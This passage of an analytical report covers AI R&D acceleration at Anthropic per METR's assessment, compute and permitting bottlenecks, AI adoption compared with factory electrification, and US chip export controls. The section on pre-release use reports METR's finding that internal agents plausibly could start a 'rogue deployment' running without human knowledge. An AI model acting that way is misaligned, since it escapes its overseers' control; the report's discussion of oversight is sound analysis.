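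The same results fit poorly with Anthropic's argument that great insights are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, two changes produced most of the gain. If that pattern continues, an AI that only does routine improvements will speed up the smaller part of algorithmic progress. Anthropic's argument is stronger if engineering matters more now than it did before 2023, which is plausible given how much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

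### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, a small METR team put in roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal data on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the results, which compare progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

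| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI's help alone would raise the rate from 1 to about 1.7. METR thinks other causes also contributed in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training computation was not one of them. Researchers told METR that AI can't yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although they see early signs of such contributions.

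The baseline may make the acceleration look larger than it was. The comparison period began six months before the first reasoning models, which Epoch AI links to faster progress across the industry. Reasoning models had been on sale for a year by October 2025, so their arrival can't explain a further acceleration after that date. But the slower months before they arrived could have lowered METR's average rate for the earlier period. METR lists unusually slow past progress as one way it could be wrong.

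These results also change the picture of Claude Mythos Preview. Judging by Anthropic's released models, progress seemed to jump once and then return to roughly its old slope. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a single jump no longer fits once METR's data on Anthropic's unreleased models is included. If that is right, people who could see only the public models mistook an acceleration for a one-time jump.

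An acceleration of this size doesn't show that the software loop has crossed its threshold, because the threshold concerns what would happen if people added no more researchers or chips, whereas Anthropic's computing power kept growing. The acceleration does count against the view that labour can't replace experiments at all. If AI labour accounts for most of the gain, labour must be able to contribute without a matching rise in computing power. But the public can't check whether Anthropic moved more of its computing power into experiments, and METR did not verify how the company divides it up.

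Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to be. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Capability depends on both software and training computation. If each supplied half the earlier growth, and computation still grows at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total.
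2. If research labour and experiments matter equally, and experiments don't increase, labour has to rise by the square of that, or ninefold. Cotra allows for smaller speed-ups too and gives a range of four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for this, the figure today may be about ten.

Cotra's tenfold figure is far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5, which covered only coding in the spring. It is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff now report informally, but such reports are a weak check because they have been wrong before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions. The tenfold figure also depends on the assumption that labour and experiments are equally important, which Whitfill and Wu could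 not establish.

Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year. By the same reasoning, the effect of a fixed tenfold gain would fade, so AI's help has to keep growing to hold progress at its new rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but that Anthropic removed the details of its analysis of bottlenecks.

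Better tests might not resolve this soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. The scores also come from tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how far they reflect real-world work.

### Repairing software and repairing the physical parts

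AI can shorten some software repairs from days to hours. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of jobs at Anthropic, Claude tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one kind of error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Once somebody has tested a software fix, copying it to every computer takes almost no effort.

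Some software work is slower. Eth and Davidson note that training a new model from scratch takes months. A company can improve an existing model in the meantime, but it can't benefit from a discovery that requires a new model until that model is trained. Larger gains from AI research may therefore arrive in steps, as training runs finish, even if the discoveries behind them come steadily.

Physical parts take longer. A new chip factory or large data centre takes years to build. AI could speed up the design and paperwork, but the remaining stages would limit the time saved. If a project needs six months of design and permits followed by 24 months of construction, an AI that cut the first stage to zero would shorten the project from 30 months to 24, or by a fifth. Robots might eventually speed up construction, but they would first have to be manufactured.

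Chip design is a more promising target because engineers do most of it on computers. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) adds chip design and chip production to the feedback loop. Existing factories could make chips with a better design, so long as it didn't need more of the scarce memory. Cunningham and colleagues describe another loop, in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. This loop could relieve the shortage, but only as fast as factories can use the money.

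How long a permit takes depends more on the officials who grant it than on how fast the application is prepared. Texas approved the gas plant at Abilene in six days without any breakthrough in AI. A regulator that wants public hearings or a year of measurements can require them however quickly the applicant works.

Because these speeds differ, a burst of software progress is more likely than smooth acceleration across the whole system. AI researchers could use up the improvements that existing chips allow within a year or two, then have to wait for new capacity. How far they would get before the chip shortage stopped them depends on the elasticity, which is unknown. Chip supply limits AI today because people and software are already good enough to use nearly every chip. Even a temporary burst, with software progressing at several times its old rate on fixed hardware, could leave the resulting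 AI far ahead of anything the public had seen.

### Using a model before its release

A company can use a model for research as soon as it is useful, months before selling it. Rules that apply only at release therefore take effect too late to control this use. If the software loop becomes strong, a developer might gain more by keeping its best model for research than by selling it, and outsiders would then see fewer signs of progress.

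Internal use also carries risks that withholding a model from the public does not prevent. Between March and June 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It reported in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

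The developer decides how much outsiders learn. Anthropic gave METR unusual access and says it removed material that could help other developers, which is a legitimate reason. But it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

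Anthropic's public statements in August show why outside access matters. The company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was literally consistent with these numbers, but it gave readers a different impression of how close the company was to a factor of 2.

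That line is in Anthropic's safety policy. The company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

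Anthropic defined the threshold, holds most of the evidence and decides when it has crossed the threshold. Its managers are therefore best placed to slow the loop, but they also have the most to lose by slowing alone. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for the industry to slow improvements in AI, and that METR was still inside the company at the time, measuring the acceleration of those improvements.

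Outsiders could get earlier warning without seeing developers' secret methods. Cunningham and colleagues want developers to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. If developers reported these figures every few months and included unreleased models, an outside body could check whether the loop was getting stronger before the next model went on sale. To stop the work, that body would still need some authority over the computers that run the research.

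## From released models to everyday use

Before a newly released model is put to use outside the company that developed it, somebody has to run it on enough computers, connect customers' software to it, turn it into a product and fit that product into existing work. For some jobs, the law also requires a licence. Any of these stages can lag, so a jump in what models can do may take years to affect the economy.

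### What holds up each stage

The first requirement is serving capacity, the computing power that answers users' requests. Meta is short of it for Muse, an agent that sends email, shops and books travel for its users. Olson (2026) reports in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem* that Muse came out in September 2026 and reached 10 million users in the US and Canada within about six weeks. Loosemore (2026) writes in *Here be dragons* that about a quarter of them use it on any given day and that each user costs Meta a lot. Meta has said it will not fully scale Muse up until it is ten times as cost-efficient, which Loosemore guesses could take a year. Training efficiency has been doubling about every nine months, and at that rate a tenfold gain would take two and a half years, but Meta could also use a smaller model or newer chips.

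Connecting to a model is usually the quickest stage. Developers offer a programming interface that lets another company's software send requests over the internet and receive answers. A business that already uses one model can often switch to its successor by changing a line of code. Delays come from the customer's testing and from the developer's restrictions, such as Anthropic keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the public for nine weeks.

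Products take longer because people have to trust them. Meta let Muse telephone businesses, then tested having human contractors quietly handle some of the calls, according to a Reuters report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *Meta Muse is People*. Agents ordered only 504 of the 320 million trips and deliveries that Uber processed in the week of Halloween, or about one in 635,000. That number may partly reflect how few agents can place an order with Uber, but it suggests that millions of people will try an agent well before they rely on one.

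Fitting AI into a company is harder still. Olson describes how Australia's Commonwealth Bank planned to cut 45 customer-service jobs, then reversed the decision when its new AI agents led to a surge in calls. The consultancy Gartner found that fewer than 10 per cent of businesses' agent projects were giving a robust return. The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* cites a poll of executives in which 45 per cent said returns from AI were below their expectations and 10 per cent said they were above. Companies may also become less productive at first, while they rebuild their computer systems and procedures.

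Liability also makes businesses cautious. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. A business that uses AI to deal with customers can therefore be liable for mistakes it may not foresee. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains why such mistakes are hard to remove. Training a model to perform well on average means accepting worse performance in rare situations, and the model may give no sign that it is in one.

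### How factories adopted the electric motor

Electric power went through similar stages, and the last, reorganising factories, took about forty years. In 1880 a typical American factory had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and they wasted between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. One broken shaft could stop a whole room. Machines also had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, whatever order the work required.

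When factory owners began installing electric motors in 1883, they replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

In the 1890s some factories adopted group drive, which gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. Managers could stop one workshop while the others ran, and place related machines together. Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel was only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so this saving reduced total costs by less than 1 per cent.

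Much larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor and the factory needs no shafts. Unit drive required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak load, while machines sharing a motor rarely all peaked at once. But managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, cranes could travel overhead where the shafts had been, and the rooms were brighter and cleaner. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

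Engineers thus knew about these gains two decades before most factories had them. Part of the delay arose because manufacturers still built machines for belts and pulleys. Cheap power from utilities also arrived late. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57 per cent. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the delay mainly to the old buildings. The full benefit required a new factory, preferably on one storey, and it was unprofitable to replace buildings that were still serviceable.

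The table gives the share of factory machinery's power that came from electric motors. The last column comes from an index of manufacturing output per hour worked, which Devine reproduces.

| Year | Electric share of power | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

The productivity gain of the 1920s would have taken about 45 years at the rate of the previous twenty. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, so a few lucky inventions can't explain it. Besides electricity, they point to the end of mass immigration from Europe, real hourly wages that were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier, and heavy investment by companies in new plants.

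Factory layout was the reverse salient here, and the motors already on sale were an overhang. Electricity's share of factory power rose fairly steadily for thirty years, but most of the productivity gain came in the last ten. So a technology can spread gradually and still affect output abruptly, although the abrupt change in this case took a decade.

### How much people and firms use AI

American surveys now track AI use closely enough to compare it with those dates. The figures below for individuals come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, except for daily use, which comes from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). The figures for firms are Census Bureau data, taken from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

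| Measure | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 60.8% | August 2026 |
| Workers who use it for their job | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| Workers who use it for their job every day | 12% | November 2025 |
| Firms that use AI | 24.6% | early October 2026 |
| Firms with 250 or more employees that use AI | 40.7% | average to early October 2026 |
| Working hours that people spend using generative AI | 5.3% | August 2026 |
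| Working time that it saves | 2.1% | August 2026 |

Other surveys produce very different figures, mostly because they count different things. At the end of 2025, 18 per cent of firms used AI, yet 78 per cent of the labour force worked for a firm that did. Allen explains that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of all firms but employ 56 per cent of workers. In addition, the 78 per cent figure comes from a survey of executives, who may feel pressure to report using AI.

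The Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice, which makes long trends hard to see. Until November 2025 it asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", and the share that said yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). It then asked about use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 per cent. Since 19 October 2026 an executive order has required the bureau to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", which may affect the answers again.

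The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent in eleven months, measured with the same survey wording throughout. This was slightly faster than firms had expected. In the surveys from December to May, 20 to 23 per cent thought they would be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Workers' use has grown much less. In the Harvard survey, the share who used generative AI for their job was 40.7 per cent in November 2025 and 45.2 per cent in May (Nordqvist 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). By August it was back to 40.5 per cent. The share of working hours spent using it also fell, from 6.3 per cent in May to 5.3 per cent in August. Summer holidays or chance could explain the drop, but these figures show no jump like the one in capability that Anthropic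 measured in April.

Use is also shallow. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that workers in many occupations use generative AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half of workers do. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that among firms that use AI, 57 per cent do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

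Most employers have so far seen little effect on jobs. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over six months. No change was reported by 95.7 per cent, an increase by 2.3 per cent and a decrease by 2.0 per cent. Bonney and colleagues found employment declines associated with building AI into a firm's operations, but not with workers' use of it for individual tasks. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten said AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firm in three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three. They answered before the stronger models of 2026 were released, so those forecasts may already be too low.

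If workers turned all the time savings reported in the Harvard survey into extra output, output per hour would be about 2 per cent higher, nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared. As a rough comparison, output per hour in American factories rose by that much about every five months in the 1920s.

### Which stages are faster than in electrification

First use has been far quicker. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites the economist Paul David's observation that only 3 per cent of homes had electric light by 1900, two decades after the bulb was invented. AI reached most working-age adults in under four years because they already had the phones, computers and internet connections it needs, whereas electric light needed new wires to every house. Harvard researchers calculate that generative AI spread through workplaces three times as fast as the personal computer.

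Even so, AI reached 5 per cent of working hours quickly. Electric motors took 16 years from their first use in a factory to reach a similar share of factory power. The measures are not equivalent, since a motor runs a machine all day and a chatbot may only help with an email, but they suggest that AI is roughly where factory electrification was in 1899 and got there about four times as fast.

| Stage | Main delay in 2026 | Compared with factory electrification |
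|---|---|---|
| Serving capacity | Chips and the cost of each user | Faster |
| Connection to the model | Restricted access and testing | Much faster |
| Products and agents | Reliability and trust | Faster to launch |
| Reorganising work | Old procedures and systems | No clear sign that it is faster |
| Liability and licences | Proving that the product is safe | Often slower |

New companies may be the first to reorganise, just as new factories were the first to adopt unit drive. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* reports that 10 per cent of firms founded in 2025 had paid for an AI service within six months, while firms founded in 2019 took over six years to reach the same share. This gap overstates how much a firm's age matters, because the older firms spent their first three years without ChatGPT or anything like it.

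Established companies could in principle reorganise faster than factories did, because changing software is quicker than putting up a building. But factory owners eventually had to replace old factories because they wore out, whereas a company can keep an inefficient approval process indefinitely.

Insurance and liability gave factory owners a reason to electrify. Belt-driven machinery needed holes in floors and walls, through which fires spread. Electric motors removed the need for these holes, and many owners then paid lower premiums. AI users seldom get a similar benefit and are more often exposed to new liability claims.

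### How AI companies fill idle chips

Companies that serve AI models have the same problem with their chips that Insull had with his generators. People ask chatbots most of their questions during the day, so a company that buys enough chips for the busiest hour will have some idle at night, and idle chips cost nearly as much as busy ones.

Epoch AI's estimates for the Abilene campus imply a cost of about $30,600 for the computing power of one H100 chip, or about 70 cents an hour over five years. Each hour of use has to cover $1.17 of that cost if the chips are busy 60 per cent of the time, but only 87 cents if they are busy 80 per cent of the time. Electricity adds about 7 cents an hour, assuming a price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, so running a chip that would otherwise be idle can bring in more than it costs even at a heavy discount.

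AI companies manage the load with discounts and usage limits. In 2024 OpenAI and then Anthropic began offering batch services that charge half price to customers who can wait up to 24 hours for an answer, which lets the company do the work when it has spare chips. Subscriptions have usage limits, and Anthropic's reset every few hours and every week. These limits are less like Insull's prices than the batch discount is, because they mainly stop heavy users from taking more than they pay for.

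A third method, which was not available to Insull, is to switch machines to a different kind of work when demand falls. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described in its *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) how it moves computers from serving users to research and training at night. Over one day in February 2025, serving occupied 278 eight-chip computers at its peak and 226.75 on average, a load factor of 82 per cent. Outside the peak, the computers not needed for serving were available for other work. The switch is easiest for reinforcement learning, because generating a model's attempts at a task is much the same work as answering users.

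Utilities expanded partly because they needed off-peak customers to use their idle capacity. This pressure is weaker for an AI company, which can use spare chips to train and improve its own models. While chips are scarce, the company will expand mainly because it wants more computing power, and idle capacity will be a minor reason.

That could change if supply overtakes demand. Agents can work overnight, so they would be well suited to using idle chips, much as all-night chemical plants used Insull's spare capacity. Olson writes that data-centre spending already depends largely on agents, whose use would have to grow roughly 20- to 30-fold to justify it. If that demand doesn't appear, companies with expensive chips to pay for will have a strong reason to cut prices and look for new uses, as the utilities did.

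### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that slow adoption will keep AI's effects gradual, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of new methods from the development of products, their adoption, and the wider changes in organisations and law that make them useful. Only invention can move at the speed of AI research. The later steps depend on people learning, companies reorganising and regulators gathering evidence, especially where errors can kill. They use factory electrification as a precedent and expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* makes a similar guess based on the history of farming and industry.

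The adoption figures of 2026 mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already warned that counts of users reveal little about how intensively people use AI. While 60.8 per cent of adults used AI, they used it for only 5.3 per cent of working hours. The precedent of factory electrification is less reassuring than they suggest, though, because productivity surged once enough factories had reorganised. AI could also shorten the reorganisation itself by rewriting old software and redesigning procedures, although surveys show little sign of this so far.

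A more serious objection is that a dangerous capability can cause harm before it is widely adopted. One person with access can carry out a cyberattack, whereas raising national productivity requires changes in millions of jobs. If one in a million of Muse's first 10 million users had wanted to do serious harm with a capable enough model, that would have been ten people. Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network in April 2026, when about four in five American firms were not using AI. Developers' use of AI in their own research also doesn't depend on outside customers.

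Slow diffusion can even make such harm worse, because defences often have to spread too. One attacker can exploit a flaw as soon as a model finds it, while thousands of organisations each have to install the repair. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same models, and that society should concentrate on protections outside the model, such as better-secured software and checks on dangerous purchases. These protections work best where an attacker has to get past an institution that can refuse, such as a bank or laboratory supplier, and less well for badly maintained computers that anyone can reach over the internet.

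The case for gradual effects is much stronger for jobs and economic growth than for misuse or loss of control, which is why Yudkowsky can expect both slow adoption and a sudden catastrophe.

### Who can slow a deployment

Regulators have the most control where a product needs a licence. In October 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and similar treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The state can stop the trial at any of these steps while few people are at risk, but 500 patients may be too few to reveal a rare error.

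On 11 November, California barred Waymo's already deployed driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a section closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles. The state imposed the ban over a rare kind of failure despite this good average, and it could restrict the one road type where the failures had occurred without ending the service.

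Private companies hold most of the control over ordinary software. Meta decides how fast Muse grows, Uber can decide whether to accept orders from agents, and a developer can close the account of a customer who breaks its rules. These companies can act within hours, but they lose sales by doing so. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and neither the developer nor a licensing board can withdraw it.

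## Export controls on AI chips

AI chips cannot be copied over the internet, so a government that controls who may buy them has some control over who can train a frontier model. The United States has restricted China's access to these chips since October 2022. Its rules are the fullest test so far of a control point in AI, because they have lasted four years and Chinese companies have had strong reasons to evade them.

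### Why hardware looked governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, argues that governments can restrict computing power more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, for four reasons:

- **It is detectable.** Large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.
- **It is excludable.** A chip is a physical object, so a seller can withhold it.
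- **It is quantifiable.** Officials can measure computing power and write a limit as a number.
- **Few firms make it.** A handful of companies dominate chip design, lithography and manufacturing.

The first reason applies to data centres much more than to chips. A large data centre shows up in satellite images, but a single AI chip fits in a bag and is worth tens of thousands of dollars. The third reason also has a drawback, since a chip designer who knows the number can design a chip that falls just below it.

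### Four years of rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, has changed its policy on AI chips about twice a year.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | China needs licences for advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment |
| October 2023 | Stricter performance limits |
| December 2024 | Licences for high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of AI chips, and a first control on model weights |
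| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20 chip |
| May 2025 | The government says it will not enforce the worldwide system |
| July 2025 | The government agrees to let Nvidia sell the H20 again |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips that serve Chinese customers from data centres abroad |

The performance limits use a measure called total processing performance:

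total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia cut the H100's link speed from 900 gigabytes a second to 400, kept its speed at AI calculations, and sold the result in China as the H800. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed test, which stopped those sales. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but reads its memory faster than the H100 does. Memory speed matters a lot when a model is answering users.

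US policy reversed most sharply on the H20. The government stopped sales to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August agreed to take 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from them. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December, President Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which scores nearly seven times as high as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, a laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country, and the exporter must list remote users with Chinese parent companies.

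The most ambitious rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have divided the world into tiers with different access to chips. It also restricted the export of weights for the most advanced closed models. Industry and allied governments objected, and the Trump administration dropped the rule within four months, before it took full effect.

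The current law dates from 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could legally rent one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main changes. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use their chips to give Chinese companies more than 12 million points of total processing performance. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, though it exempts many American-owned customers. It formally repeals most of the 2025 framework, including the control on model weights. None of the main changes Morrison Foerster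 lists affects January's policy on the H200.

Twelve million points is about 760 H100s, less than a thousandth of the computing capacity at Abilene. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, in 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, so 760 similar chips could repeat that run in about five months. But if Greenblatt's guess about Claude Mythos Preview is right, training it took about 300 times as much computation as training V3, and 760 chips would need more than a century to repeat it. Under the limit, Chinese companies can therefore rent enough computing capacity for experiments and modest services, but far too little to train a frontier model.

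### China's share of computing capacity

In 2025 Epoch AI found that about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had catalogued was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. The catalogue covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, but ownership figures also indicate an American lead. The five big American cloud companies hold at least 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, which leaves at most 29 per cent for China and everyone else.

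Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, can't yet fill the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Its best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, did about 80 per cent as many calculations per second as an H100, so 200,000 of these chips would equal about 160,000 H100s, or a sixth of Abilene's computing power. Some private analysts thought Huawei could make several times as many, and Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, which would still provide less than half of Abilene's computing power.

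*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version of Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, will arrive three quarters earlier than planned, and that the company admits it can't make enough chips to meet demand. The Straits Times (2026), in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, adds that Huawei now makes its own memory and links large numbers of chips into clusters, partly to make up for its individual chips being behind Nvidia's.

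Huawei's chairman says that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). The claim is hard to check but plausible, since Deng (2026) reported in June, in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon were set to dominate China's AI server market. Higher sales are weak evidence of the chips' quality, though, because the US and Chinese governments have kept Nvidia's best products out of the market.

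### What got through

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, most likely about 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a much larger figure, citing data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. That is more than three-quarters of the power OpenAI's computers drew at the end of 2025. Depending on the age of the chips, it is equivalent to roughly one to two million H100s, at least six times Huawei's 2025 output by Kessler's figure. The comparison is rough because the SemiAnalysis number comes from a single firm and seems to be a running total rather than a figure for one year.

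Huawei also obtained chips from TSMC, which was not allowed to supply it. The Washington think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million logic dies for Huawei's Ascend chips on orders from other companies. An Ascend 910C contains two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips. Since January 2025, American rules have required chip factories to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip unless someone shows otherwise, and the November 2026 rule limits the ways to overcome that presumption.

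This suggests that the controls worked best on the products that were hardest to move. China has had to do without the newest lithography machines, but it has received many chips.

### How many months behind

Most estimates of the gap between Chinese and American AI compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a fair but imperfect substitute for comparing the two countries directly, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed models are American. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days between an open model's release and the date when a public closed model first matched its score.

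| Estimate | Gap |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, at release | 130 days |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3, at release | 95 days |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release on 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Other measurements give a longer gap. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. But its trend for reasoning models is 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. That difference suggests that developers of open models have tuned them to the public tests, so the private figure is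 probably more accurate.

The newest Chinese models have narrowed the gap on some tests. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Alibaba said in November that its Qwen4-Max rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg, but it hasn't released the weights.

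Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Chips aren't the only cause of a gap. Amazon can buy all the chips it can afford, yet its open model, Ergo, is still about three months behind Moonshot's.

### Did the controls buy time?

One reading is that export controls kept American developers ahead in computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but notes that Chinese companies are finding workarounds.

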